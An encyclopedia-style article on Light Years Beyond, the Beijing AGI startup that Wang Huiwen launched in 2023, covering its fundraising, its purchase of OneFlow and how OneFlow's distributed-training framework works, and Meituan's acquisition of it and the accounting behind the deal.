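# Light Years Beyond, Wang Huiwen's Chinese AGI startup of 2023

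## Wang Huiwen's offer to build a Chinese OpenAI, February 2023

Light Years Beyond (光年之外, Guangnian Zhiwai) was a Beijing startup that Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, launched in February 2023 to build a Chinese counterpart to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Over the next four months it raised money from venture investors and bought control of OneFlow, a small company that made software for training AI models. Light Years Beyond had not yet released a model when Meituan agreed on June 29, 2023 to buy the whole business for about two billion yuan.

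In its stock exchange filing on the purchase of Light Years Beyond, *Connected Transactions in Relation to the Acquisition of the Entire Interest* (2023), Meituan called the company a "leading AGI innovator" and gave its main business as research and development of large language models. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Nobody had built one in 2023. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the network guesses the next fragment of a passage, and a program compares the guess with the real text and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely. After enough rounds, the network can write by adding one predicted fragment after another. ChatGPT is based on this technology.

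Many founders in 2023 saw replicating ChatGPT as a step toward AGI. The Chinese investment fund High-Flyer named its new model-building unit DeepSeek that May, and *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported that the fund wanted both to replicate ChatGPT and to research AGI.

### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in mainland China or Hong Kong (Gordon, 2023, *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'*). Chinese companies therefore had a very large home market with no American competitor. Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that Chinese developers could not easily use OpenAI's key model because it was closed and outsiders could access it only through OpenAI's own interface. "It's already a bottleneck, so why aren't we doing it?" he asked, as translated in ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*.

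The large companies moved first. By mid-February 2023, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba had all announced alternatives to ChatGPT, and the share prices of Chinese AI companies were soaring, according to *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* (Matsakis, 2023). On February 13, the Beijing city government promised support for companies developing rivals to ChatGPT. By early May, almost every major Chinese technology company and some startups had announced a similar product, according to *The ChatGPT Rush Hastens China's Race in Artificial Intelligence* (Shan and Chua, 2023).

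Academics and people from foreign companies had typically started China's AI ventures, but in 2023 senior figures from the country's own technology giants began leaving to do so, according to Caixin's *China's AI Charge Part 2* (2023). At the end of March, TechNode (2023) published a list of founders that included Kai-Fu Lee, once president of Google China; Jia Yangqing, a vice president of Alibaba who had written the deep-learning software Caffe; and Zhou Bowen, former head of the cloud and AI unit at the retailer JD.com. Zhou posted a call for recruits on February 26 and three days later announced hundreds of millions of yuan in early funding.

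Investors were moving as quickly elsewhere. Wang Xiaochuan, who founded the search engine Sogou, had a company and US$50 million by April and a working open-source model by June, according to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes (2023). Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, told Chinese media that investors sought him out almost daily in March, and estimated that as many as 50 Chinese firms were working on large language models.

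AI investment in China was still small by American standards. The consultancy Preqin counted US$4 billion in the year to mid-June 2023, against US$26.6 billion in the United States. The gap in the number of deals was narrower. The United States had about 447 AI venture deals, and China had more than two-thirds as many, up from about half over the previous two years. Chinese investors also had fewer attractive alternatives to AI. Deloitte's *中国TMT行业投融资趋势展望* (2023), a review of Chinese technology, media and telecoms deals, found that investment in the whole sector shrank sharply in the first half of 2023, while AI became its most sought-after field.

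### Wang Huiwen before 2023

Wang Huiwen was 44 that February and had made his career in consumer internet services. He earned a degree in electronic engineering at Tsinghua, where he shared a room with Wang Xing, later Meituan's chief executive. The two worked together for most of the next two decades, and Jiang's *Meituan CEO Wang Xing breaks social media silence to show support* calls Wang Huiwen Wang Xing's long-term aide. In 2005 they and others started Xiaonei, one of China's first social networks for college students, which later became Renren. Wang Huiwen later founded another site, Taofang.

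Wang Xing started Meituan in 2010 as a group-buying site, where customers bought together to get discounts. Accounts differ on when his old roommate, Wang Huiwen, joined. Sun (2023), in *Meituan's Co-founder Aims to Build OpenAI-style Company in China*, wrote that he was a founder in 2010, while Yang (2023), in *Meituan Co-Founder Rushes to ChatGPT Trend, Investing USD 50 Million to Start*, wrote that he joined in 2011. Meituan calls him a co-founder. Yang credited him with leading Meituan through what the Chinese press called the "Thousand Groupon War", when many near-identical discount sites competed. He then ran food delivery, taxi-hailing and bicycle sharing, and taught a course on internet product management at Tsinghua's business school that people in the industry followed closely.

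He retired in December 2020. Yu recalled in *Lightyears away* that Wang had said he did not like managing other people and wanted more time with his family. In his farewell email, Wang put his success down to the size of the Chinese market: "I was just too lucky." He kept his seat on Meituan's board, however, and was still an executive director when he announced his startup. Meituan did not announce his move to a non-executive seat until March 24, 2023, a date it repeated in its *Voluntary Announcement* (2023) that May.

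Between leaving Meituan and turning to AI, Wang took an interest in blockchains and Web3, a loose name for internet services built on them. In February 2023 he changed the line on his social media profile from "learning crypto" to "learning artificial intelligence", according to TechNode. "I do not understand AI technology currently, and I'm trying to learn," he wrote that month on Jike, a Chinese microblogging site.

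### Three days of posts

Yang followed the announcements day by day. On the evening of Saturday, February 11, Wang posted what he called his "Artificial Intelligence Manifesto" to his friends' feed on the messaging app WeChat. He had US$50 million to invest and, at this point, wanted to join someone else's company. He asked for no salary or particular title. Many entrepreneurs among his contacts replied asking to team up.

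By Sunday he would no longer consider an existing company. "The great new era should be matched with a brand new life form," he wrote, in Yang's translation, and he invited people to form a team with him.

On Monday morning Wang announced that he would build "China's OpenAI". He was putting US$50 million into a Beijing company at a valuation of US$200 million. His investment would account for 25 percent of the shares and he would take none personally, which seems to mean that he claimed no founder's stake beyond what his cash bought. The other 75 percent would go to leading research and development staff, the only people he was hiring in this round. He added that top venture capital firms had already subscribed US$230 million for the next round. He wanted people fanatical about AI changing the world and people who wanted it to benefit all of humanity, according to Lu and Liu (2023), in *Meituan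 Co-Founder Comes Out of Retirement to Set Up China's OpenAI*.

Wang wrote that his one judgement about AI so far was that he must take part in it. Shen Peng, the founder of the insurance and crowdfunding company Waterdrop, called this way of investing "simple, unpretentious and even dry".

The company Wang named was an existing one that he was reviving. Chinese corporate records showed that he had registered it in July 2018 with capital of one million yuan and was its only shareholder.

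### What the terms amounted to

Wang's US$50 million for a quarter of the company implied a valuation of US$200 million. Only US$50 million of that was cash. The rest was the value Wang put on the shares he was keeping for researchers he had yet to hire. A recruit who received one percent would hold shares worth US$2 million on paper, backed by US$500,000 of Wang's money. Wang had picked both the sum and the percentage, and no outsider had bought shares at this price, so the US$200 million is best read as his opening offer.

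Lu and Liu put Wang's fortune at about US$1.4 billion, based on the 2022 Hurun rich list, so his US$50 million outlay was less than four percent of it.

The US$230 million is the least certain of the figures, because its only source in February was one line in Wang's own post. Reporters interpreted that line differently. Sun wrote that the venture firms had "committed" the money, TechNode treated it as a pledge that Wang claimed to have, and Lu and Liu wrote that the company was "looking to raise" it. Yu wrote as though the round had closed and had lifted the valuation above US$200 million, which cannot be right. Gao, in *Former co-founder of Meituan enters the AI field*, misprinted the sum as US$2.3 billion but also passed on the most useful reporting, from the Chinese business outlet Waves. According to Waves, as of mid-February no firm had signed a formal investment document and nobody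 had settled the valuation for the round. Gao named two of the interested firms, Source Code Capital and ZhenFund.

The missing valuation mattered because the size of each stake depended on it. Had investors put in US$230 million when the existing company was valued at US$200 million, they would have owned about 53 percent of it. Wang's stake would have fallen from a quarter to under 12 percent, and the researchers' from three-quarters to about 35 percent. For the new investors to end up with only a quarter, the company had to be worth US$920 million after their investment, with no product to justify the higher valuation. The US$230 million also equaled nearly six percent of all the Chinese AI investment that Preqin counted in the year to mid-June.

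The 25/75 split of shares that Wang announced in February was only a plan, and it did not match the ownership that Meituan listed in June 2023. A holding company wholly owned by Wang had 76.72 percent of the Cayman Islands company through which investors held their shares. Meituan said Wang had paid nothing for this stake because he was the founder. The investors held the rest, and the list included no separate block for researchers. Wang may have meant to hand out shares from his own holding later.

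### The case for backing him, and the doubts

A venture fund considering Wang's offer had no team to interview and no product to try. Part of the case for investing was that large models might become platforms like Android and iOS, on which Tencent, ByteDance and Ant Group had built huge businesses in messaging, video and payments while many of their American rivals were shut out of China. Wang Changhu, a former head of ByteDance's AI laboratory who was starting his own company, called it "at least a once-in-a-decade opportunity". If that was right, a fund would lose more by missing the winner than by backing a few failures.

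There was also reason to think a Chinese team could succeed. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Matsakis that China would probably recreate something like ChatGPT relatively quickly, though not quite as good. Researchers at Tsinghua had already published GLM-130B, a large language model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier. Sheehan did not expect the American chip export limits of October 2022 to put China at a significant disadvantage over the next few years. An investor who accepted all this could see the task as copying an existing product, which required money, computers and good engineers under someone who could organise them.

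Wang had a strong claim to be that person. He had built consumer products, run very large operations, and come through a price war against many similar companies, which was roughly what the Chinese model business was becoming. He also knew he lacked research expertise, and Yu described a plan in which Wang would run the company and leave the research to those best qualified. Wang told prospective recruits that their only concern at the company would be showing their talent. In April he still held that talent mattered more than capital in AI at that moment, according to Caixin's *Meituan Co-Founder Scouts Talent for ChatGPT-Like Venture* (2023), a view consistent with his offer of three-quarters of the shares.

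Pan Helin of Zhejiang University was less sure, and told Lu and Liu that Wang was taking a bit of a chance. Pan thought AI companies would be judged on their applications and the reputation these earned among users, and that it remained to be seen whether Wang's company could manage that. This was an odd criticism, since Wang knew consumer products best. Yu and Yang raised stronger objections. Yu pointed out that "hardcore technologies like AI are not his specialty", and Yang said it is never easy to start from zero against companies with extremely high technical thresholds. A founder who cannot judge research has to trust somebody else to choose the researchers, and Wang did not yet have such a person. His experience of price wars was also of limited help, because a discount site can open in one city and learn from its customers, while a company training a large model spends heavily before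 it has any customers.

Some of the doubts applied to every new Chinese AI startup. Jiang's *Chinese tech veterans jump into AI start-ups amid ChatGPT frenzy* reported that analysts who spoke to the *South China Morning Post* thought new companies would struggle against Baidu and Alibaba. Chinese law required companies to censor politically sensitive content, which is hard to do with a program whose answers nobody can fully predict. Most of the leading AI researchers China produced went on to live and work in the United States, so the people Wang wanted were scarce. "Investors are chasing the concept," said Grant Pan, the chief financial officer of the wealth manager Noah Holdings, whose subsidiary invested in Chinese venture funds, including ZhenFund. Pan said the commercial use was not yet clear.

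Wang clearly needed technical people. Former Meituan employees offered to join within hours of the Monday post, and so did Li Zhifei, an AI specialist who had created the voice search engine Chumenwenwen. By the following week, there was a rumour that Wang would acquire a team by buying West Lake Xinchen, an AI company in Hangzhou. The company's founder, Lan Zhenzhong, who had worked in AI research at Google, denied the rumour on February 20, according to Pandaily's *AI Startup West Lake Xinchen Searches for CEO*.

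## Raising money and buying a technical team, March to June 2023

Wang Xing, Meituan's chief executive, was the first person to publicly back Wang Huiwen, his old roommate. In early March 2023 he wrote on WeChat that he would join the Series A of Light Years Beyond, its first large round of outside investment, and become a director, according to Dou (2023), in *Meituan CEO Joins Co-Founder's OpenAI-Like Startup*. He was investing his own money, not Meituan's. Caixin's *Meituan’s Billionaire Co-Founder Joins China’s AI Chatbot Rush* (2023) noted that he had largely kept a low profile in recent years.

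Yu, in *Meituan CEO to invest in old friend’s AI venture*, quoted Wang Xing as "both excited and worried" about the effect of large AI models. Longport's *Domestic Top 5 AI Startups, Who is China's Open AI?* (2023) translated more of his post, in which he said he was excited by the productivity the models would create and worried about their impact on the whole world. He wrote that he had to support Wang Huiwen, since Wang Huiwen was determined to embrace the wave.

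Wang Xing was investing as a friend, as he had done before. Yu noted that Wang Xing had been an early investor in the carmaker Li Auto and the crowdfunding platform Shuidichou, both founded by close friends. He did not announce an amount this time, but Meituan later gave it as US$5 million, a tenth of what Wang Huiwen had promised to put in himself. TechNode had reported that Wang Xing would be the startup's president. Meituan did not say whether he ever joined the startup's board.

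### The first recruits

By late March, Source Code Capital and ZhenFund, the two venture firms that had been interested in February, had invested in the company, according to Pandaily's *Meituan Co-Founder’s AI Startup to Acquire OneFlow Technology*. Liu Jiang, a vice president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had also joined the team. The academy, a research institute, had worked with Tsinghua University on Wudao, an earlier Chinese project to build large models. On March 26 Ma Zhankai announced that he was joining too. Ma had been a consultant to Meituan and, before that, the product manager in charge of the search company Sogou's input method, software for typing Chinese characters.

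Ma's move is better attested than Liu's because Ma announced it himself. The evidence for Liu's move is Pandaily's report, which did not describe his job. Wang Huiwen also said that he had two co-founders, one with a background in infrastructure and the other in algorithms, but Pandaily named neither. The infrastructure specialist sounds a lot like Yuan Jinhui, whose company Wang was about to buy.

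### The purchase of OneFlow

Yuan had a doctorate from Tsinghua's computer science department and had been a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Asia. In 2017 he founded OneFlow, a Beijing company that made a deep-learning framework, software that engineers use to define, train and run neural networks. The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported on March 27 that Light Years Beyond would buy OneFlow, and Pandaily called the deal the first acquisition in China's AI market since the ChatGPT frenzy began.

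A day later, Caixin's *Meituan Co-Founder’s AI Startup to Buy OneFlow Technology* (2023), citing several unnamed people, added that the deal was a share swap and that OneFlow's board had approved it. Neither company immediately responded to Caixin's questions. Paying in shares rather than cash would have suited Light Years Beyond, which did not close its Series A until May.

Light Years Beyond completed the purchase in April, according to Meituan's filing, which is a better authority than the press reports that generally date it to late March. The filing also shows that the startup bought only part of OneFlow. At the end of June, the startup's Beijing company held 46.52 percent of OneFlow, Yuan held 34.63 percent, and a partnership held the remaining 18.84 percent. Yuan owned 94.42 percent of that partnership, and Zhao Zhen owned the rest. Including his share of the partnership, Yuan's interest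 in OneFlow was about 52 percent, more than the buyer's.

Meituan nevertheless described OneFlow as controlled by Light Years Beyond. A shareholder with less than half of a company can control it through voting agreements or board seats, but Meituan did not say what the arrangement was.

Nobody published a price, but TMTPost's *Meituan Buys its Co-founder Wang Huiwen’s AI Venture Light Year* (2023) cited an estimate of 500 million yuan for the whole of OneFlow, which would make the 46.52 percent stake worth about 233 million yuan (US$32 million). OneFlow's accounts would not have supported anything near that valuation. The company lost 22.7 million yuan in 2021 and 19.2 million yuan in 2022, and ended 2022 with net assets of only 566,832 yuan, enough to cover about eleven days of losses at that year's rate. It probably needed new money soon. Anyone could download its framework for free, so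 Wang mainly stood to gain the team that had built it.

### How OneFlow's framework worked

OneFlow's main product was the framework, although Meituan's filing and some press reports called the company a developer of large language models. Pandaily compared the framework with Google's TensorFlow, Facebook's PyTorch and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. In all of these, an engineer describes a neural network as a series of mathematical operations, and the framework turns that description into instructions for the processors.

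This arrangement works poorly for large language models because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not fit in one processor's memory. Engineers have to spread the work over many processors and arrange for them to exchange results. In *OneFlow*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2021) argued that TensorFlow and PyTorch were designed before this need arose and that the add-ons for it were complicated. In their design, the engineer specifies how each table of numbers is distributed across the processors, and the software works out the exchanges.

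There are three kinds of label. "Split" means each processor holds a piece of the table. "Broadcast" means each holds a full copy. "Partial-value" means each holds a full-size table with incomplete entries, so the processors have to combine their tables, usually by adding them, to get the real one.

A very small example shows all three. Let X be the input, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let W be the weights, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). To multiply them, take a row of X and a column of W, multiply the numbers in pairs and add. The top left entry of the result is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the whole result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Two processors, A and B, can share this work in several ways:

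| Layout | Processor A | Processor B | Full result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X split by rows, W copied | Row (1, 2) times W gives row (19, 22) | Row (3, 4) times W gives row (43, 50) | Stack the rows |
| X copied, W split by columns | X times column (5, 7) gives column (19, 43) | X times column (6, 8) gives column (22, 50) | Put the columns side by side |
| X split by columns, W split by rows | Column (1, 3) times row (5, 6) gives rows (5, 6) and (15, 18) | Column (2, 4) times row (7, 8) gives rows (14, 16) and (28, 32) | Add the two tables |

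Data parallelism splits the input by rows. It is simple, but both processors must store all the weights. One form of model parallelism splits the weights by columns, so each processor stores only half of them, which makes a very large model possible. Both tables can also be split so that each processor produces only partial sums. The processors must then add their results to get any correct entry, as in 5 + 14 = 19 and 6 + 16 = 22.

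The layouts differ in how much data the processors have to exchange. Suppose both processors need the full result for the next step. If each has one finished row, each sends its two numbers to the other, four in all. If each has partial sums, each sends four numbers, eight in all. Yuan and colleagues noted that connections between processors are ten to a hundred times slower than memory within one. A real model has billions of numbers, so these exchanges can take up much of the running time.

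One advantage of partial sums is that the processors can sometimes delay adding them. If the next operation is to multiply by another table V, and both processors have a copy of V, each can multiply its own incomplete table by V, and they can add the results afterwards. This works because (P + Q)V = PV + QV, where P and Q are the two incomplete tables. Other operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, need the true sums first. GShard, a Google system with similar labels, had no label for partial sums, and its designers suggested combining them immediately.

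When one operation's output table isn't in the layout the next operation needs, OneFlow inserts the exchange automatically. Its engineers also changed how the framework schedules work. In TensorFlow, an operation could start as soon as its inputs were ready and then run out of memory, which might crash or freeze the training. In OneFlow, each operation tracks its ready inputs and free memory, and waits until it has both.

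### What the framework could contribute

Yuan and colleagues compared their framework, OneFlow, with Megatron-LM, a specialised library for training large language models. They used both to train GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on four machines with eight Nvidia V100 processors each. OneFlow was faster. It was already ahead on a single processor because it merged more small operations into larger ones. The labels were not the main reason for its lead, since the two systems divided the work in essentially the same way.

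The labels did more to reduce programming. The team needed 300 lines of code to reproduce ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing up the records training keeps for each weight. The original took about 2,000. OneFlow's version also used less memory and trained GPT-2 faster.

This was useful experience for a company that wanted to train a large language model. A team that lays out the work badly pays for processors that sit idle while they wait for data. But the test was small, with 32 processors, and users still had to choose many of the layouts by hand. Future work included automating that choice and improving recovery from machine failures, which matter more in longer training runs and on more machines.

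Pandaily seems to have overstated the value of the purchase. It argued that the framework is the most challenging part of building a large model, since a company can buy computing power and obtain data, and that OneFlow gave Wang critical support there. But Megatron-LM already did the same job for language models, and a framework can't fix a badly designed model. The company still had to collect and clean text, design the model, decide how to train it to answer questions, secure enough processors, and make a product people wanted. Wang knew about products, but he was still hiring for the research. TMTPost reported that he had told Caixin his main partners were in place but that he was looking for people in large models, algorithms and applications.

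After the purchase the team had 70 members, according to Lu and Lv (2023), in *China’s Meituan Buys Co-Founder’s AI Startup for USD285 Million*.

### The Series A round of May 2023

Yu had written in March that Wang's US$50 million was "far from enough to train a chatbot", and cited training costs of US$4.6 million for GPT-3 and up to US$12 million for more sophisticated models. Wang could have paid for at least four training runs at those prices, so a stronger reason to doubt the sum was enough is that training runs are only part of the expense. Tian Taoyuan, an AI researcher quoted by Longport, estimated that OpenAI spent US$200 million on salaries and US$500 million on computing power each year.

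Light Years Beyond raised its Series A in May through two companies. Investors paying in dollars bought shares in its Cayman Islands company. Its Beijing company borrowed RMB366.9 million, about US$50.5 million, by issuing convertible bonds, which lenders may exchange for shares under agreed conditions. The Cayman company also issued warrants, which are rights to buy its Series A shares later on agreed terms. Chinese startups often pair convertible bonds with warrants so that investors with yuan can lend in China now and own shares abroad later. That was probably the arrangement here, although Meituan did not say that the same investors held both.

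Meituan never stated the valuation, but its filing contains what is needed to work it out. Wang Xing paid US$5 million for 0.43 percent of the Cayman company. HongShan, a fund of the venture firm formerly known as Sequoia China, paid US$28 million for 2.44 percent. Dividing each price by the stake it bought gives:

- Wang Xing: US$5 million ÷ 0.0043 = US$1.16 billion
- HongShan: US$28 million ÷ 0.0244 = US$1.15 billion

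The small difference comes from rounding the percentages, and US$1.15 billion fits both. This is the value after the investment, excluding the warrants. If the warrant holders had put in another US$50.5 million at the same price, the total would have been about US$1.2 billion.

It is less clear what the remaining investors paid. In June, Meituan agreed to pay US$200.7 million for their combined 20.41 percent stake. If they had invested the same amount, they bought at a valuation of only about US$0.98 billion. At HongShan's price, their stake would have cost US$34 million more. Meituan did not explain the difference. Some of them may have bought earlier at a lower price, which would fit Pandaily's report that two funds had already joined by March. Or the 20.41 percent may include shares that OneFlow's former owners received in the swap without paying cash. The OneFlow stake's estimated value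 of US$32 million is close to the difference, but that could easily be a coincidence.

Meituan named only two outside investors, Wang Xing and HongShan, so theirs are the only confirmed investments. The other names come from the press. TechNode's *Meituan co-founder’s startup raises $230 million, achieves unicorn status in 100 days* (2023) reported in early June that Source Code Capital had led the round with US$80 million. It also reported that Tencent had put in US$50 million, and that the venture firm 5Y Capital and Su Hua, founder of the video app Kuaishou, had put in US$40 million each.

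These investors may well have taken part, but the reported amounts conflict with Meituan's figures. They add up to US$210 million, more than the US$200.7 million that Meituan gave for all the unnamed shareholders. At a valuation of US$1.15 billion, Source Code's US$80 million would have bought about 7 percent of the company, but Meituan said that none of these shareholders held more than 5 percent. Unless Source Code divided its investment among several funds or put some of it into the Beijing company's bonds, the US$80 million figure is wrong.

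Outside investors seem to have put in about US$284 million, including the bonds. That agrees with Lu and Lv's source, who said the round had raised more than the rumoured US$230 million. It was a lot for a new company, but it would have lasted less than five months at the spending rate Tian gave for OpenAI.

Wang Huiwen's 76.72 percent stake was about three times what he had announced in February, and Meituan did not explain the difference. If he had divided the company with researchers as planned before the investors bought in, the investors' purchase would have reduced his stake to about 19 percent and the researchers' to about 58 percent. Those two stakes add up to roughly what he held, so he apparently still owned everything that investors had not bought, including any shares meant for staff.

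Wang may have paid in the US$50 million he had promised, although Meituan recorded no cost for his shares. Meituan put the Cayman company's book value at US$283.6 million, about US$50 million more than the outside shareholders were to receive. Wang's investment would account for the difference almost exactly.

### What the company had produced by June

Light Years Beyond formally started operating on April 6, according to Longport, less than three months before the sale. TechNode noted in early June that the company had not yet unveiled a product. By the end of that month it had published no model or research paper, and there is no public record of it buying computing power or taking a position on AI safety.

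Its bank balance also suggests that it had not bought many processors. Meituan put the group's net cash at about US$285 million on June 29, slightly more than outsiders seem to have invested in total. Even if Wang had also put in his US$50 million, the company could not have spent much more than that.

Several rivals were well ahead. Longport reported that Zhipu AI, founded by the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie, had worked with the university on GLM-130B in 2022, and that more than 1,000 research institutions had since asked to download or use it. Langboat, a Beijing startup, had released a chat model in March. The closest comparison is MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, which had more than 100 staff and had built its own models for text, speech and images. Around the start of June, MiniMax raised over US$250 million at a valuation of more than US$1.2 billion, and investors had just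 valued Light Years Beyond at nearly as much.

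## The sale to Meituan, June 2023

On June 25, 2023, Meituan announced that Wang Huiwen would leave its board the next day for personal health reasons. He had no disagreement with the company, according to Meituan's *Resignation of a Non-Executive Director and an Authorized Representative* (2023). Meituan therefore withdrew his re-election from the shareholder vote at its June 30 annual general meeting.

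Meituan could manage without Wang. He had become a non-executive director in March to make time for his other affairs, and Meituan's *Re-designation of Director* (2023) shows that he also gave up his extra voting rights in the company. Light Years Beyond was in a much harder position because it had no product and depended on him.

The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark reported that Wang told his team and investors about the problem once he realised he had to give up all his jobs. He then contacted Tencent, ByteDance, Kuaishou and Meituan to look for a solution, according to Li's (2023) retelling of GeekPark's account in *Meituan Settles Biggest AIGC Deal in China*. Li did not report what any of the four offered. All four were natural candidates. Tencent and Kuaishou's founder were reportedly investors already, and ByteDance had its own AI laboratory. Meituan was run by Wang's old roommate,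 who had said on May 25 that the company was developing its own large model but had nothing to show yet, TMTPost reported.

Meituan signed the purchase agreement on Thursday, June 29, after the stock market closed. Every shareholder and warrant holder of the Cayman Islands company was a party to it, so the talks had probably begun before Wang's resignation became public.

### What Meituan agreed to pay

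The price consisted of US$233,673,600 in cash, RMB366,924,000 of convertible bonds that Meituan took over, and one yuan. TMTPost put the total at 2.065 billion yuan.

Meituan needed two agreements because Wang alone owned the onshore company, in Beijing, while he and the investors shared the offshore one, in the Cayman Islands. Buying only the Cayman shares would have left him as the legal owner of the Beijing company. Each agreement therefore depended on the other going through. Meituan set out the payments as follows:

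| Recipient | What it gave up | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Huiwen's holding company | 76.72% of the Cayman company | Nothing |
| Wang Xing's holding company | 0.43% of the Cayman company | US$5,000,000 |
| HongShan | 2.44% of the Cayman company | US$28,000,000 |
| Other shareholders | 20.41% of the Cayman company | US$200,673,600 |
| Warrant holders | Rights to buy Series A shares | None listed |
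| Wang Huiwen | All of the Beijing company | RMB1 |
| Bondholders | Their bonds | RMB366,924,000 |

The warrant holders agreed to surrender their warrants, and the Cayman company agreed to cancel them. Otherwise the holders could have used them to buy new shares in the company, and Meituan would no longer have owned all of it. If the warrant holders were also the bondholders, as seems likely, they got their money back through the bonds.

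Meituan promised to put enough money into the Beijing company for it to repay the bondholders RMB366.9 million, rather than paying them directly. If the company had RMB300 million available, for example, Meituan would add RMB66.9 million. Meituan would therefore have to put in at most RMB366.9 million, and it may have put in much less.

The bonds, worth about US$50.5 million, were not Wang Huiwen's, although he had promised US$50 million in February. Near the end of its filing, Meituan defined the bondholders as third parties independent of the company and its connected persons. Wang was a connected person because he had recently been a director. The same definition excludes Wang Xing and HongShan.

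### Whether Meituan paid anything for the business

Adding the bonds to the cash gives a price of about US$284 million. Light Years Beyond had a "net cash position" of about US$285 million on the day of the sale. Lu and Lv compared the two figures, which show that Meituan was getting back in cash roughly what it paid, and so was buying the team and the technology for almost nothing.

That comparison is only right if the US$285 million still included the money owed to the bondholders. "Net cash" normally means cash after subtracting debt. If Meituan used the term in that sense, it had made a large profit:

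| | Bonds not yet subtracted | Bonds already subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cash held by the startup | US$285.0 million | US$335.5 million |
| Repayment of the bonds | US$50.5 million | US$50.5 million |
| Cash left for Meituan | US$234.5 million | US$285.0 million |
| Paid to shareholders | US$233.7 million | US$233.7 million |
| Gain to Meituan | US$0.9 million | US$51.4 million |

A gain of US$51.4 million would have been close enough to the US$50 million Wang promised that one could have supposed he had paid in the money and was leaving it to Meituan.

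Meituan's later accounts rule this out. The purchase closed in August, and Meituan's *2023 Interim Report* (2023) put the startup's cash at about US$286 million and its identifiable net assets at about RMB1,675 million, after subtracting the RMB367 million of bonds. The interim report converts RMB1,675 million to US$234 million, which implies about 7.16 yuan to the dollar. At that rate:

- US$286 million in cash is about RMB2,047 million
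- Subtracting RMB367 million of bonds leaves about RMB1,680 million

This matches the reported RMB1,675 million within rounding. If Meituan had already subtracted the bonds from the US$286 million, the net assets would have been over RMB2 billion. The "net cash" in the June filing was therefore cash before subtracting the bonds, and Meituan made no US$51 million gain. Meituan's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) repeats these figures in the audited accounts.

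Meituan paid RMB1,675 million for the shares, the same as the net assets it received. It therefore had no visible excess over identifiable net assets to record as goodwill, which normally covers things like the skill of the staff. Cash minus bonds accounts for essentially all of the net assets, so the OneFlow stake must have added very little, although a press estimate three months earlier had valued it at about RMB233 million.

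The accounts also make it less likely that the startup still held much of Wang's US$50 million, because its cash was little more than the roughly US$284 million that outside investors seem to have supplied. Either Wang had not paid in his US$50 million, or the company had spent about as much as he had paid in. He probably paid in something, since the company had to pay its staff.

The book values in the June filing do not settle the question of Wang's investment. Meituan reported book values of US$283.6 million for the Cayman company, which seems high enough to include his investment, and RMB348.4 million (about US$48 million) for the Beijing company without OneFlow. The total is about US$332 million, some US$46 million more than all the cash in the group. Meituan published no breakdown, but part of the total must have been something other than cash, such as money that one company owed the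 other or that an investor had yet to pay in.

### Why Meituan's shareholders did not vote

Meituan was buying a company from its own co-founder, its chief executive and a fund controlled by another of its directors. Hong Kong has special rules for such deals, known as connected transactions. The rules are meant to protect shareholders as a whole and to stop directors and large shareholders from taking advantage of their positions, according to *Hong Kong regulatory compliance*, a guide by the law firm Charltons.

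Under Chapter 14A of the Hong Kong stock exchange's listing rules, connected persons include a company's directors, their associates, and anyone who was a director in the previous twelve months. Wang Huiwen had left Meituan's board three days before the sale, so he was still a connected person. Wang Xing was also one, as a sitting director. Neil Shen, a non-executive director, controlled the HongShan fund through a chain of companies and partnerships.

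Wang Xing and Shen abstained from the board vote because both stood to receive money from the sale, Wang Xing through his holding company and Shen through his fund. The other four directors, executive director Mu Rongjun and three independent directors, judged the terms fair and in the interests of Meituan's shareholders as a whole.

Shareholders also get a vote if the deal is large enough relative to the listed company. The exchange measures size in several ways, and Meituan reported that the highest measure for the purchases from connected sellers was more than 0.1 percent but less than 5 percent. In that range, a company must announce the deal but does not have to send shareholders a detailed circular or get independent shareholders' approval. As a rough check, the whole price, including the bonds, was about RMB2.04 billion, or 0.8 percent of Meituan's total assets of RMB244.5 billion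 at the end of 2022.

Shareholders met for the annual general meeting the day after the signing, but Meituan had sent out the agenda on June 8. A separate vote of independent shareholders would have been a real check on the sale, because Wang Xing could not have decided it. According to Meituan, he held about 44 percent of the votes on most matters in March 2024.

The price left the connected sellers little room to profit. Wang Xing and HongShan received exactly what they had invested in May, and Wang Huiwen received one yuan. Recovering all their money was still a good result for Wang Xing and HongShan, since the startup had just lost its founder. Meituan's shareholders took on the team's future costs.

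### Refund, rescue or purchase of talent

Meituan gave technology and talent as its reasons for the purchase. It wrote that the deal would strengthen its position in AI and help with its mission, "we help people eat better, live better". The company had no further comment for *Meituan acquires AI startup Light Year* (Cheng, 2023). Reporters explained the purchase differently, with TechNode (2023) describing the US$234 million as a refund to the startup's investors and Li calling the deal a bailout.

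The payments look very much like a refund of what each investor had paid. Meituan repaid Wang Xing and HongShan to the dollar and arranged for the bondholders to get back their principal. It paid HongShan more for each percent of the Cayman company than it paid the unnamed investors, and it paid Wang Huiwen nothing. A buyer who wanted the company as a going business would normally offer one price for shares of the same kind. The evidence for a refund is weaker for the unnamed investors, who received most of the money, because Meituan did not publish what they had paid for their shares.

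Wang gave up the most on paper. At the price HongShan had paid in May, his 76.72 percent stake was worth about US$880 million. That value depended on someone paying the May price for a company without its founder, and Meituan paid about a fifth of the May valuation for the whole company. Meituan confirmed that the investors' Series A shares were preferred, but it did not publish the rights attached to them. Preferred shares often entitle investors to their money back before the founder receives anything, in which case a sale for what investors had put in would leave nothing for Wang.

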